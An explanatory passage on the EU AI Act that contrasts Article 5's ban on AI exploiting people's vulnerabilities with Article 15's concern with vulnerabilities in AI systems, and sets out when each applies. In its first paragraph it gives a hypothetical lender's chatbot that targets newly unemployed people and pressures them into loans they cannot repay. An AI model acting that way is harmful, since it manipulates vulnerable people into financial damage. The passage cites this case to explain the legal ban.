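Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behavior and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. For example, a lender's chatbot might identify people who have just lost their jobs and pressure them into loans they can't repay. In this case the borrower is vulnerable and the chatbot is the risk source. Article 15 instead deals with vulnerabilities in the AI system itself, where the risk source is an attacker.

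The ban covers systems that have this effect even if nobody intended it, so "exploit" in Article 5 doesn't always mean deliberate use. The vulnerability also doesn't have to be intrinsic. Losing a job can make a person vulnerable, and finding another can end the vulnerability without any change in character or health. Armstrong's view of vulnerability fits Article 5 better than ISO's definition does.

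The two articles also apply from different dates. Article 5 has applied since February 2, 2025. The original Act would have applied Article 15 to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but Golpayegani and colleagues report that amendments entered into force in July. The European Commission's proposal for these amendments would have delayed the high-risk requirements until no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Companies should therefore check the amended Act for their deadline.
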